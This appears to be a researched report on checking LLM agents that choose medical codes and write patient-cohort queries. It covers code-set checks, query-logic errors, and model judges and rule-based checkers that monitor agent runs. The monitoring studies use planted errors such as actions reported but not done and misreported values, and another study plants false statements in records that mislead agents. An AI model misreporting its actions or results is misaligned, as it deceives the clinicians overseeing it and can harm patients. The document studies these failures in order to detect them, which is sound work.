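A study of a smaller code system had much better results. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. For each of 437 short expressions that people had typed into a search engine in Brazilian Portuguese, the researchers ran a search and asked the models to choose a code from the results. Twenty-eight models had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one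 number between 0 and 1, above 0.8. The best was GPT-4.5 (preview version), with 0.87. Nearly all the larger models returned only codes that existed.

The task was easier because ICPC-2 is far smaller than SNOMED CT, the expressions were short, and the search covered everyday terms and acronyms as well as official names. The models were also given between 10 and 200 results instead of five. The search engine accounted for most of the best model's score. Always taking its first result scored 0.804, and the best model added about seven points.

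Even there, GPT-4.5 often chose real codes that were wrong. On its best run, about 19% of the codes it chose were wrong. It still chose wrongly about one time in six when de Almeida and colleagues counted only the cases where a right answer was on the list. Some of these errors reflect mistakes in the answer key. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the annotators accepted only one of two codes that both seem reasonable.

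Most models also tended to pick a code when the search had not returned a suitable one. One expression was the single word "inguinal", which means "of the groin" and could refer to a pain, a hernia or something else, so the right answer was no code. In an agent, picking a code anyway would replace an invented code, which software can easily catch, with a valid but wrong one, which is harder to find.

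*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial patient records for testing, hardly relies on the language model to choose SNOMED CT codes. Its software discards any code the model proposes and looks up the name of the diagnosis or finding instead. It first tries an exact match with official names and synonyms. If that fails, it tries a translation from the ICD-10 code (for diagnoses only), then a nearly exact match, and finally the concept with the most similar meaning. That last step accepts fairly loose matches, so the resulting code is certain to exist in SNOMED CT but may be wrong for the diagnosis or finding.

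A strict lookup can also leave gaps. The same project found LOINC codes for only 28.9% of its laboratory findings (1,009 of 3,488). Most of the rest were conclusions, such as a type of acid build-up in the blood, rather than single measurements. LOINC was the wrong code set for these, so they kept their SNOMED CT codes. A person can at least see from such a gap that something needs attention.

### Membership of an approved code set

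Checking a code against an approved code set tests whether it suits the question, whereas the earlier checks test only whether it is real. Someone with clinical knowledge has decided which codes count as type 2 diabetes for a stated purpose, and software rejects any others. The code for type 1 diabetes passes the check digit, exists and is active, but it fails this check. The tumour-size code would also fail in a search for blood counts.

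What the check proves depends on who chooses the code set. If the agent chooses both the set and the codes, a pass shows only that its choices agree with each other. For example, when a pharmacist asked the Nottinghamshire agent about PERT, it counted patients on pertuzumab. Its codes presumably belonged in the pertuzumab set, so they would have passed the check even though the agent had chosen the wrong set.

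For common questions, a hospital can fix the code set in advance, so that "type 2 diabetes" always leads to the same list. For unusual questions, the agent will have to choose a set, and it should show the set's name next to the user's own words. A pharmacist who sees "PERT" beside "pertuzumab" has a fair chance of spotting the error. The hospital also has to check that the approved set is neither too broad nor too narrow, because software cannot establish this by confirming that a code is in the set.

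### What a proof of "zero hallucination" covers

*Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that its system, which assigns ICD-10 codes to hospital notes, never outputs a code that does not exist. Yu works for Zyter|TruCare, a health software company.

In the system, a language model and a set of stored rules propose codes, and each proposal must pass five tests. The code must be in the official ICD-10 list. The note must contain evidence for the condition, must not deny it ("no sign of pneumonia"), and must describe it as current rather than past. The code must not clash with another code under ICD-10's rules.

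The system assigns a code only if the code passes all five tests, and one of those tests passes only codes on the official list. Every code the system assigns is therefore on the official list.

This is correct however bad the model is, but the argument relies only on the test against the official list and would hold without the other four. It would also hold for a program that drew codes from the official list at random, or one that never assigned any codes. The argument doesn't refer to the patient, so it cannot show that a patient with a diabetes code has diabetes.

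Yu acknowledges this limit and distinguishes codes that do not exist from real codes for conditions the patient does not have. A second proof shows that every assigned code has supporting evidence in the note "as determined by" the system's evidence test, so the guarantee is only as good as that test. Looking up a code in a list is exact, whereas the tests for evidence, denial and timing use approximate methods such as similarity of wording.

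In a trial on 5,000 hospital notes, 12% of the codes the system assigned were wrong. Errors in the answer key may account for part of this, because the notes had codes from the older ICD-9 and most translations to ICD-10 were approximate. Where the translations were exact, 7% of the assigned codes were wrong.

Some of the trial's other numbers cannot be right, however. Yu reports that under one setting GPT-4 got 90% of its codes right and that 18% of its codes did not exist, which adds up to more than 100%. When Yu switched off the test for denials, 8% of the output codes reportedly did not exist. This conflicts with the proof, because the test against the official list was still supposed to be running. Either the figure is wrong or the software did not work as described. A proof covers only the design, so a buyer still needs to test whether the installed software follows that design, for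 example by entering made-up codes and confirming that the software rejects every one.

### Support in this patient's record

The last check in the table compares the code with the patient's own data. Checking the code against an official list cannot replace this step, because a real code can still be wrong for the patient, and finding that error requires reading the sentence the code was attached to. In the study by Born and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 removed annotations with this error. One note recorded that a patient "admitted that he had lost 10 lbs", and the engine had attached the code for admission to hospital. Another said that a patient had nausea but "no vomiting", and the engine had attached the code for vomiting.

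Yuan and colleagues report a more dangerous mistake, in which a model misread a haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c and gave the patient a diabetes code. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and doctors measure it mainly to look for anaemia. Haemoglobin A1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and a high value indicates diabetes. A haemoglobin of 13 grams per decilitre is normal for many adults, but an A1c of 13% would mean very poorly controlled diabetes. The researchers do not give the patient's value or know how common such errors are.

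That diabetes code could pass every check up to and including membership of an approved diabetes set. A weak evidence check might pass it too, because the word "haemoglobin" is in the record. To catch the error, the checker has to compare the test name, unit and value in the laboratory entry with what the diagnosis requires. Ordinary software can do much of this when the entry has a LOINC code, because the two laboratory tests have different codes, but a person or a second model has to read results that appear only in free text.

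A second model can also replace one wrong code with another. In another example from Yuan and colleagues, the first model coded an abnormal level of lead in the blood when the right code was for an unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry. The verification step changed it to an unspecified substance not normally found in blood. The researchers judged this closer in meaning, but it was still wrong and was now labelled "verified".

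For a query about a group, the equivalent check is to open some of the selected charts and see whether those patients fit the question. This can expose a wrong code set that passed every automatic lookup. It helps less when the record itself is wrong. The London man whose AI-generated record listed diabetes he did not have would pass a check that looked only for a diagnosis in the chart. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to look for the blood test that should support the diagnosis.

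## Why can valid codes still return the wrong patients?

The checks described so far apply to one code at a time. A query also has logic that sets which patients to consider, what period to search and what to count. If any of these is wrong, the database still runs the query and returns a believable number.

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives the example question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" "Over 18" could mean over 18 today or over 18 at diagnosis. Queries for the two readings would use the same codes, but a 30-year-old woman whose doctor first recorded the condition when she was four would be counted only under the first.

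### How the logic goes wrong

Most of the mistakes in the table come from *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 3,915 questions about the records of 365,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The denominator and unit examples are traps set for agents at the drug company Bayer in *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026).

| What is wrong | What the user wants | What the query does |
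|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients whose first hospital stay involved a certain diagnosis | Accepts patients who got the diagnosis in a later stay |
| Denominator | The share of adult women who have had cervical screening | Includes women who no longer have a cervix |
| Time window | Patients who came back to hospital at any time | Counts only those who came back within 30 days |
| Unit | Patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL | Compares 250 with results in mmol/L |
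| Counting grain | The diagnoses that affect the most patients | Counts pairs of test results and diagnoses |
| Code set too broad | Patients with one specific asthma code | Accepts every asthma code |
| Code set too narrow | Patients with ileus, a stalled bowel | Uses three ICD-10 codes and drops the older ICD-9 ones |

The unit error removes some of the sickest patients. A glucose of 20 mmol/L is about 360 mg/dL, well above the threshold of 250 mg/dL, but the query compares 20 with 250 and leaves that patient out. The denominator error makes a clinic look worse than it is. If 700 of 1,000 women have had cervical screening, the query gives a rate of 70%, but if 100 of the others have no cervix, the correct rate is 700 out of 900, or 78%. If the query counts test results instead of patients, a patient who had the same blood test ten times counts ten times towards each of her diagnoses.

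The agent that added the 30-day window had to list the most common insurance types among returning patients. The correct answer was Medicare (6), Medicaid (6) and private (2). The agent found only Medicaid (2) and private (1), omitting Medicare, which should have tied for first. In the asthma case, the agent counted 33 patients instead of 15. It had also loosened the drug condition to accept any prescription whose name contained "acetaminophen", so the broad code set may not explain the whole difference.

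### 771 patients instead of 250

One question in EHR-Complex is about patients whose first hospital stay included a diagnosis of colonic diverticulosis (small pouches in the bowel wall) and a kidney function test. It asks how many of them had any microbiology test during their second stay. The agent answered 771, but the correct answer was 250.

The agent looked for each patient's earliest stay with both the diagnosis and the kidney test, then checked the next stay. It should have looked only at each patient's first stay. Three made-up patients show the difference.

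| Patient | Stay 1 | Stay 2 | Stay 3 | Should count? | Agent counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Diverticulosis, kidney test | Microbiology test | None | Yes | Yes |
| B | Broken hip | Diverticulosis, kidney test | Microbiology test | No | Yes |
| C | Diverticulosis, kidney test | No microbiology test | Microbiology test | No | No |

The agent's method finds every patient it should, because if a patient's first stay qualifies, it is also their earliest qualifying stay. If the agent made no other mistake, its 771 patients were the right 250 plus 521 like patient B. Those 521, about two thirds of the group, did not belong, although each had the right diagnosis, the right test and a later microbiology test.

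The agent took "first hospitalization" to mean the earliest stay that qualifies. This reading was plausible, because another group of questions in the same benchmark uses phrases such as "an initial admission with diagnosis…" in that sense. A doctor typing a question between appointments is unlikely to notice the difference between the two readings, and could not detect it from the number 771.

Agents do much worse on questions about groups than on questions about one patient. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, had the best overall score of the models Qiao and colleagues tested, though newer models have come out since. Its accuracy across the six topics averaged about 85% for single patients and 45% for groups. The scoring is strict, so a near miss of 249 would fail just as 771 does. But bad questions don't seem to explain the low scores. Reviewers examined 500 of the tasks that four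 strong model set-ups had all failed and judged 95% of them valid.

### Patients missed and patients wrongly included

A score that counts 249 and 771 as equally wrong is a poor measure of the effect on patients. Boyle and colleagues evaluated ClinQueryAgent, the NHS agent in Nottinghamshire, by comparing the patients each query returned with a reference list. They calculated precision, recall and F1 by counting patients instead of codes.

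Suppose 200 patients should be on a list. The agent returns 160 patients, and 120 of them are right. Its recall is 120 of 200, or 60%, because it missed 80. Its precision is 120 of 160, or 75%, because it wrongly included 40. F1 follows from the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

An agent that returned 250 patients, 150 of them correctly, would have the same F1 while missing 50 patients and wrongly including 100. If the list is for medication reviews, the longer list is probably safer, because staff can remove a wrongly included patient when they open the chart but can't spot a missing patient from the list. In the diverticulosis case, recall would be 100%, precision 32% and F1 0.49.

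ClinQueryAgent's trial ran from June 2025 to February 2026, with 128 NHS staff from 15 practices covering 148,319 patients. Boyle and colleagues turned 82 of the staff's requests into a test and wrote a reference query for each. They ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, sending the requests either in separate chats or one after another in a single chat.

| Set-up | F1, separate chats | F1, one long chat |
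|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| With a retrieval sub-agent | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| With a retrieval sub-agent and a medical vocabulary | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The single agent ran its own searches, so the results of every earlier search stayed in the conversation. One search can return hundreds of concepts, and Boyle and colleagues blame this clutter for the drop to 0.12. The retrieval sub-agent started each search with an empty conversation and returned only a short list. All three set-ups chose from the same library of ready-made concepts, so invented codes can't explain the difference.

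The test that produced the 0.12 was harsher than normal use, because the 82 requests came from separate conversations and nobody would ask them all in one chat. The 0.75 is an average over requests, so it could mean that most lists were perfect and a few were useless, or that nearly every list was somewhat wrong, and a practice would need to know which.

The vocabulary added little on these requests, but it raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.85 on 100 requests of the form "List patients who take X", where X was a British brand name. The single agent scored 0.26.

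### What the trial's feedback can tell

In this trial, the agent confused PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy) in the pharmacist's query with pertuzumab, probably because its search tool matches strings of letters and "pertuzumab" begins with "pert". Possibly none of the patients it counted were on pancreatic enzymes, so precision and recall could both have been zero.

In another case, an analyst asked how common personality disorders were among people aged 15 and over. The agent failed to find the concept for that age group, wrongly assumed none existed, and gave an approximate answer.

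Boyle and colleagues learned of both errors because users marked the answers as not useful. Users rated only 47 of 354 chats, 29 positively and 18 negatively. The count of 18 does not match the paper's error analysis, which refers to 14 negative responses, or its table of cases, which has 12 rows. Six of those rows are requests that the agent was never built to handle, such as adding a new user.

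The paper concludes that most queries acceptably matched what users wanted, but positive ratings and a lack of complaints are weak evidence for this. A pharmacist who knows roughly how many patients take enzymes may notice a strange count, but a user without that knowledge may not, and so may not complain. In five of the 29 chats with a positive rating, the user had not opened the results.

### Testing agents on known traps

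Ziletti and colleagues tested for this kind of error with EPITRAP, a set of 156 questions, each built around one recognized mistake in epidemiology. One is about the one-year incidence of gout, meaning new cases. A patient who has had gout for ten years and sees a doctor about it this year is not a new case, so a correct query must exclude people with an earlier diagnosis. An answer passes if its logic avoids the mistake, whatever steps the agent took.

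The researchers compared agents with a fixed pipeline that writes a query, looks up the codes, runs the query and reports the result, with no chance to revise the logic. The agents could inspect the data, run test queries and revise their queries in response. Both the supplier's own format and OMOP, a shared research format, were used for the American hospital records, but three questions were left out of the OMOP version.

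| System | Supplier's format | OMOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 50% | 49% |
| Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 | 75–83% | 62–84% |
| Agents using DeepSeek V4-Pro | 72–75% | 57–75% |
| Agents using gpt-oss-120b | 38–54% | 47–61% |

The ranges cover different agent software and instructions. On average, gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the three models, did not beat the pipeline by a statistically significant margin. The freedom to explore and revise seems to help only a model that can recognize when something is wrong. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to criticize its own reasoning raised its score on the supplier's format from 75% to 83% with one kind of agent software, but such instructions did not help consistently elsewhere.

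Even the best agents fell for about one trap in six. That understates their errors because each question tests for only one mistake, so an agent could correctly exclude the old gout cases but use the wrong age limit and still pass. Language models graded the answers. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the answers for one format and 13% for the other, and a third model decided those cases.

Bayer's staff also used the system for real projects. Between July and September 2026, 36 people made about 13,000 tool calls. Ziletti and colleagues describe four types of failure, without saying how common each was:

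- The query answered the wrong question plausibly, for example by counting billing records instead of hospital stays.
- The code set drifted. Automatic expansion added codes beyond the intended condition, or a list that looked complete lacked codes that the data actually used.
- The agent reported figures from sparse data without a warning. An average might cover only the few patients with a recorded value, or the agent might treat a missing diagnosis as proof that a patient was healthy.
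- The result depended heavily on units, time windows, incomplete follow-up or the order of events.

Ziletti and colleagues also report over 95% accuracy on routine descriptive questions. A simple count of patients with a common diagnosis is therefore much safer than would be expected from the EPITRAP scores.

### What a clinician can see in "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide"

Boyle and colleagues claim that showing a query as plain logic, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide", makes it easy to verify. A clinician reading that line would notice a wrong drug, an OR in place of the AND, or a missing age limit.

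Other errors are in how the two terms are defined. One of the codes behind "Diabetes 2" is "History of diabetes type 2". Whether a patient with only that code should count depends on the purpose. Someone in remission may still need eye checks, but probably shouldn't count in an audit of current blood-sugar control. "Semaglutide" includes the three-month limit on prescriptions, so a patient whose last one was 14 weeks ago is excluded. The concept's full name includes "last 3 months", the only detail a clinician could have checked, but the shortened version omits it. Neither name would show that a code was missing, for example because nobody had added a new strength of the drug.

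The logic itself also gets harder to read as a query grows. Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026), in *CohortFlow*, describe an agent that edits an existing query when the user corrects it. In their example, a user asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension and then adds that patients must be under 40. The right query is:

> (type 2 diabetes OR hypertension) AND under 40

If the agent puts the brackets in the wrong place, it gets:

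> type 2 diabetes OR (hypertension AND under 40)

The wrong version includes a 70-year-old with diabetes. In 35 corrections where the researchers could compare the logic, CohortFlow got the logic right 86% of the time, while an agent that rewrote the whole query did so 94% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, and both used a small model, Qwen3-8B. In a separate trial, all 13 of CohortFlow's test queries ran successfully, but Chen and colleagues warn that this does not show the selected patients were clinically right.

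Experts also disagree about logic when they share the same codes. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues had nine research teams rebuild the patient group from a published study. All the teams received the same code sets, so only their logic could differ. *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2023) quotes the results. The teams fully matched the reference version on an average of four of ten criteria, and their groups ranged from a third to ten times the correct size.

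*OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2022) reports that all nine teams were confident they had correctly translated the study, which covered users of GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide. The teams were writing queries rather than checking them, and the study's own description may have been vague. Still, if specialists with a full day and the right codes could be that wrong and that confident, a busy clinician's approval of a long query is weak evidence that it is right. Queries do seem easy to verify when they are short and built from code sets the user already knows.

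### Asking before counting

An agent can avoid some of these errors by asking what the user means. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had 14 doctors question a small hospital database through two interfaces running GPT-5.4. When a question was unclear, one interface guessed the meaning and explained its guess, while the other asked the doctor what they meant. Across the main study and two pilots, the second interface asked for clarification after 24.8% of freely worded questions (40 of 161), but after only 1.8% of questions the researchers had fully specified. Test scores from fully specified questions therefore don't show how well an agent handles unclear ones, which may make up about a quarter of real questions.

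The interface asked most often about the definition of the patient group (36%), then the definition of a measure (24%) and the unit to count or group by (19%). Most of these exchanges took one round. Ten of the 14 doctors had more trust in the interface that asked questions and none had less, although some complained that it asked too many. The study measured satisfaction but not whether the final answers were correct.

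Agents can't be relied on to ask for clarification. CohortFlow asked about only one of eight deliberately ambiguous corrections, and the agent that rewrote the whole query asked about four. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents often drop questions they had listed as relevant. Its remedy is to keep the list outside the agent and block the final query until every question on it has an answer.

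To avoid needless questions, an agent can run a query for each reading of a request before asking the user which one they meant. *CLARA* (2026), a system for cancer genetics data, uses the results in deciding whether to ask. If two readings of "over 18" return 148 and 149 patients, the choice may hardly matter for a budget, but totals of 148 and 61 would justify asking. Similar totals can still contain different people, so for a list of patients to call, the agent should also compare the names.

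In Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's approach, the model instead rewrites the question in full, and the user confirms or edits it. For example, a question about patients over 17 with atopic dermatitis becomes a count of unique patients who were over 17 at their first diagnosis. The rewritten question gives a clinician more to check than two concept names joined by AND.

Their method, CLUES, also estimates which answers need attention. The model produces several readings of a question and several queries for each. If the readings differ, the question is ambiguous and the user should clarify it. If one reading keeps producing different answers, the model is unstable and a person should review the query. In a test of 2,180 answers from five models, the quarter that scored high on both measures contained 48 of the 95 errors. Reviewing only that quarter would miss the other 47 errors, including those a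 model makes the same way every time. In the study, Gemini 3 Pro's errors tended to be of that kind.

### Reviewed code sets and patient counts

The most direct remedy for errors inside the code set is for people to review a set once, record its purpose and reuse it. Building one automatically for each question is risky. *Retrieve, Then Classify* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a much older model, found only about 10% of the right codes from memory, while a plain search found 55% but returned about 13 irrelevant codes for every right one. A mistake in a reused set, however, affects every query that relies on it, so each set needs a named owner and a date for its next review.

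The ASCENT system saves its code lists for reuse, records where each list came from, and can show how many patients have each code. These counts reveal errors that aren't visible from the codes alone. A count of zero for a common drug suggests that the hospital records it under another code. If "History of diabetes type 2" adds 200 patients, someone should decide whether they belong. That decision affects a total less when the code adds only two patients, but it still matters to those patients.

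Epidemiologists already run similar checks on patient groups they build by hand. *Analysis of Dual Combination Therapies Used in Treatment of Hypertension* describes software that shows which codes brought patients in, what other conditions and drugs those patients have, and how the rate of new users varies by age, sex and year. A sudden jump in one year may reflect a change in coding rather than in the disease. A profile of the patients returned by the PERT query would have shown a group of people with breast cancer.

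### Checking whether the answer is plausible

Ziletti and colleagues found that implausible zeros, near-perfect matches and counts far from clinical expectations often pointed to a wrong table, code system or unit. They came to rely on checking results for plausibility because all the serious errors came from queries that had run successfully.

A case from England, with no AI involved, shows how a data-entry error can make a search return the wrong patient. In 2004 a clinician entered a height of 145 cm and a weight of 145 kg for an 11-year-old boy, Alexander Reid, which gave a body mass index (BMI) of 68.97. His BMI at age nine had been 14.88. According to the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2024), an inquest heard expert evidence that a search for people vulnerable to Covid selected him 17 years later because of that entry. BJGP Life's *Clerical error clinical risk and the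 automation of primary care* reports that he received the AstraZeneca vaccine earlier than his age alone would have allowed and died six weeks after his second dose. The article's warning concerns the clerical error and its spread through automated systems, not the safety of the vaccine.

According to TPP (2024), a supplier of GP record systems, neither the record system nor the later national data extraction tested for unlikely BMI values, and the practice missed the error even though GPs were supposed to check every patient flagged as high risk. NHS England (2024) says its national risk tool probably did not select the patient, because the tool treated any BMI above 47 as 47. It adds that local areas could make their own lists, which it cannot comment on.

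Software can easily flag a BMI of 69 in a child. The diverticulosis count is harder to flag because 771 patients is plausible for a large hospital. Someone would have reason to doubt it only after comparing it with another figure, such as the total number of patients with diverticulosis at their first admission, or after opening a few charts and finding a patient whose first admission was for a broken hip.

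## Which errors can software or a second model catch?

An agent's log contains much of what a reviewer would need to catch the agent's mistakes, but nobody has time to read every log, so software has to do some of the review. A rule-based checker is ordinary software that tests an agent's steps against fixed rules, such as "every order must be for the patient named in the task". A model judge is a second language model that reads an agent's work and flags errors. The two tend to catch different mistakes, and both can raise false alarms, flagging correct work as faulty.

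### Planting errors in correct runs

To measure what a check catches, researchers need runs whose errors they already know. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, made such runs by planting errors in correct ones. Two open-weight agents first attempted the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, the early benchmark of mostly single-step tasks on a simulated FHIR server, plus 15 extra potassium and magnesium orders. Ghafouri kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and scripted correct runs where the agents had produced nothing suitable, for a total of 193 correct runs.

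Each of the 416 faulty runs is a copy of a correct run with a single error added. In some, the dose is ten times too high or too low. In others, the agent's search for a laboratory result is missing, but the order that depended on that result is still there. Six open-weight judge models read the correct and faulty runs separately. The study included no proprietary judges, so stronger models may do better.

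Counting how many faulty runs a judge flags isn't enough, because a judge that flags everything would get full marks. This can really happen. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in the work of a simulated customer-support agent, and one small judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the correct ones. Ghafouri therefore uses Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination:

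> paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their correct twins

If a judge flags 90% of the faulty runs and 60% of their correct twins, it scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0.

### What the judge has to see

The table shows how the scores changed as the judges saw more of each run. In every row, the judges had instructions to check each step.

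| What the judges saw | Score when the error left the answer unchanged | Score when the error changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The score in the first row is near zero because those errors left the answer unchanged. Suppose an agent has to check a patient's potassium before ordering a supplement, and its final answer is "Potassium ordered." If it skips the check, the answer is the same. A judge shown only the task and the answer gets identical text for both runs, so on average it must flag them equally often. A more capable model would have the same problem unless it could query the record itself.

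One of Mohammadi's judge models was given only the request and the reply. On four error types that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Without the correct runs for comparison, the judge could appear to be detecting the errors.

Seeing the agent's tool calls helped the judges mainly with errors in its actions, such as a wrong dose. To detect a misreported value, a judge also needs to see what the record returned. Showing the judges these responses raised their score on this error by 0.64. Across all errors, the responses raised the score by 0.39 over tool calls alone.

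Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall score, and it lowered their score on misreported values by 0.18. A wrong figure may look better supported when the agent repeats it in its reasoning, though the study did not test this. When shown everything, the judges scored 0.75 overall.

### What each method catches

Ghafouri compared the judges with the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker on the same errors. In the last column, an error counts as caught if a majority of the six judges flagged it.

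| Planted error | Runs | Benchmark grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
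| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Valid but wrong code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader has the best total, but it would be no use on a ward because it needs reference answers, which real questions don't have. It also missed all 38 skipped laboratory checks because it evaluates the orders and the final answer, not the searches before them. An agent can therefore pass the benchmark even if it orders potassium without checking the patient's level.

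The checker caught every skipped check and none of the codes that were valid but wrong for the task. Its rules covered the patient's identity, the required checks, the dose, the reported values and whether each claimed order existed, but not whether a code fitted the task. The judges could compare the code with the task, and a majority flagged all 60. Each wrong code was for a different test, drug or referral, so the judges might find subtler errors harder to catch, such as the code for the right knee instead of the left. A rule listing the approved codes for each task would have caught many of the wrong codes, so the checker's result doesn't show a limit of software in general.

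The judges had the most trouble with misreported values. In nine of 40 sampled cases where a judge had called a run safe, its explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record, but the judge hadn't treated the error as a reason to flag the run. Clearer instructions might fix some of this, but it is more dependable to have ordinary software copy the value directly from the record into the answer.

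Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors. They missed about one in five of the 60 misreported values but caught every error of the other types. The 97% total is therefore misleading for a hospital whose doctors mostly ask for individual results.

There are other reasons not to expect 97% in practice. Each faulty run had only one error, the tasks were short and the records were simulated. Several of the planted errors were exactly the kind the checker's rules were designed to find. The study can't be used to estimate the checker's false alarm rate, because it included only correct runs that had passed the checker. Ghafouri graded the potential harm of each error by fixed rules, but no clinician reviewed the grades.

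The checker flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

### What fixed rules can enforce

A checker can also run before an action takes effect and block it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how many safety requirements ordinary code could enforce in this way. Language models drafted the policy for MedAgentBench, which is a weakness because a hospital would write its own. Of the 57 requirements that applied to the agent's behaviour, code could enforce 34. Nearly half of those needed only a check on the details of a tool call, for example that the patient in the request matches the patient the user has authorised. Others made the software ask the user for confirmation,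 so that the agent could not decide whether to ask.

The researchers built 23 of these rules and tested GPT-5, now an old model, on the benchmark's 300 ordinary tasks. Its instructions included the full policy in every version of the test. When the software did not enforce the rules, GPT-5 still broke at least one in 39% of tasks when it wrote its own requests to the server, and in 23% when it had purpose-built tools. When the software enforced the rules, GPT-5 broke none, because the software rejected every request that would have broken one.

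The agent completed 67% of tasks when the rules were enforced, compared with 59% using the same tools without the rules. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps a blocked agent by explaining what was wrong, so the agent can try again.

The guarantee covers only what somebody has written into the rules. The team did not implement ten of the enforceable requirements because it lacked the medical knowledge they needed, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital pharmacist could supply much of that knowledge. Ghafouri's checker had a similar gap and caught only 30% of the unit errors. Other requirements, such as "do not invent information", are too open-ended for fixed rules and need a judge model or a person.

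### How many warnings are real

Most of a judge's warnings can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. When given the whole run, Gemma 3 27B caught 85% of the errors Ghafouri planted and flagged 3% of correct runs. Its score of 0.81 tied for the best. The table applies those rates to 10,000 runs.

| | 1% of runs faulty | 5% faulty | 25% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
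| Errors caught (85%) | 85 | 425 | 2,125 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 75 | 375 |
| Correct runs | 9,900 | 9,500 | 7,500 |
| False alarms (3%) | 297 | 285 | 225 |
| Warnings that are real | 22% | 60% | 90% |

Ghafouri reports 25% and 63% for the first two columns. The difference comes from rounding, since a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% would produce the published figures. Either way, if one run in a hundred is faulty, about three in four warnings from one of the best judges in the study would be false.

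Only the agent's error rate changes across the three columns; the judge stays the same. The checker flagged about 25% of the runs from Ghafouri's two agents, so for agents like those most of the judge's warnings would be worth reading. If a hospital replaced such an agent with a much better one, the judge would find far fewer errors and raise somewhat more false alarms, because more of the runs would be correct. A judge that was useful in a pilot can therefore become a nuisance after an upgrade, because a larger share of its warnings are false.

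Detection rate alone is also a poor guide to which judge to use, because it doesn't account for false alarms. The judge gpt-oss 120B had the highest detection rate, catching 96% of the errors, but it flagged 14% of correct runs. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only about 6% of its warnings would be correct.

False-alarm rates are also hard to measure from small tests. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of its warnings that were real could be between 55% and 100%. Lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1% would take about 370 correct runs with no false alarms.

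### Errors that agents make themselves

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because each contradicts an otherwise correct run. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own. In October 2026 they ran six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on made-up German radiology records. The agents had to record whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding, draft notes for a cancer meeting or update the status of a follow-up scan. In nearly half the cases, one outside document contained a plausible but false statement. For example, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

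| Checks before each change to the record | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions and patient matching | 19.4% |
| Also 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Also a model judge (Gemma-4-31B) | 13.2% |

The rules and the judge together removed about a third of these errors, though the reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance. This result isn't directly comparable with the 97% because Eminovic and colleagues counted the errors left after the agents had revised their work, and their baseline already included a check for the wrong patient, one of the easier errors to catch. The one-third figure is probably still a better guide to what a hospital would gain.

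The agents usually made these errors after reading the misleading document, rather than by overlooking something. They opened the document in 83% of the runs that contained one, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the wrong written statements in those runs cited it as their source. A rule that checks whether a cited source exists will pass such a statement, because the letter is real and names the side given in the statement. A model acting as judge may also rate the statement as well supported. Replacing Gemma with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge for two of the agents didn't reduce errors any further.

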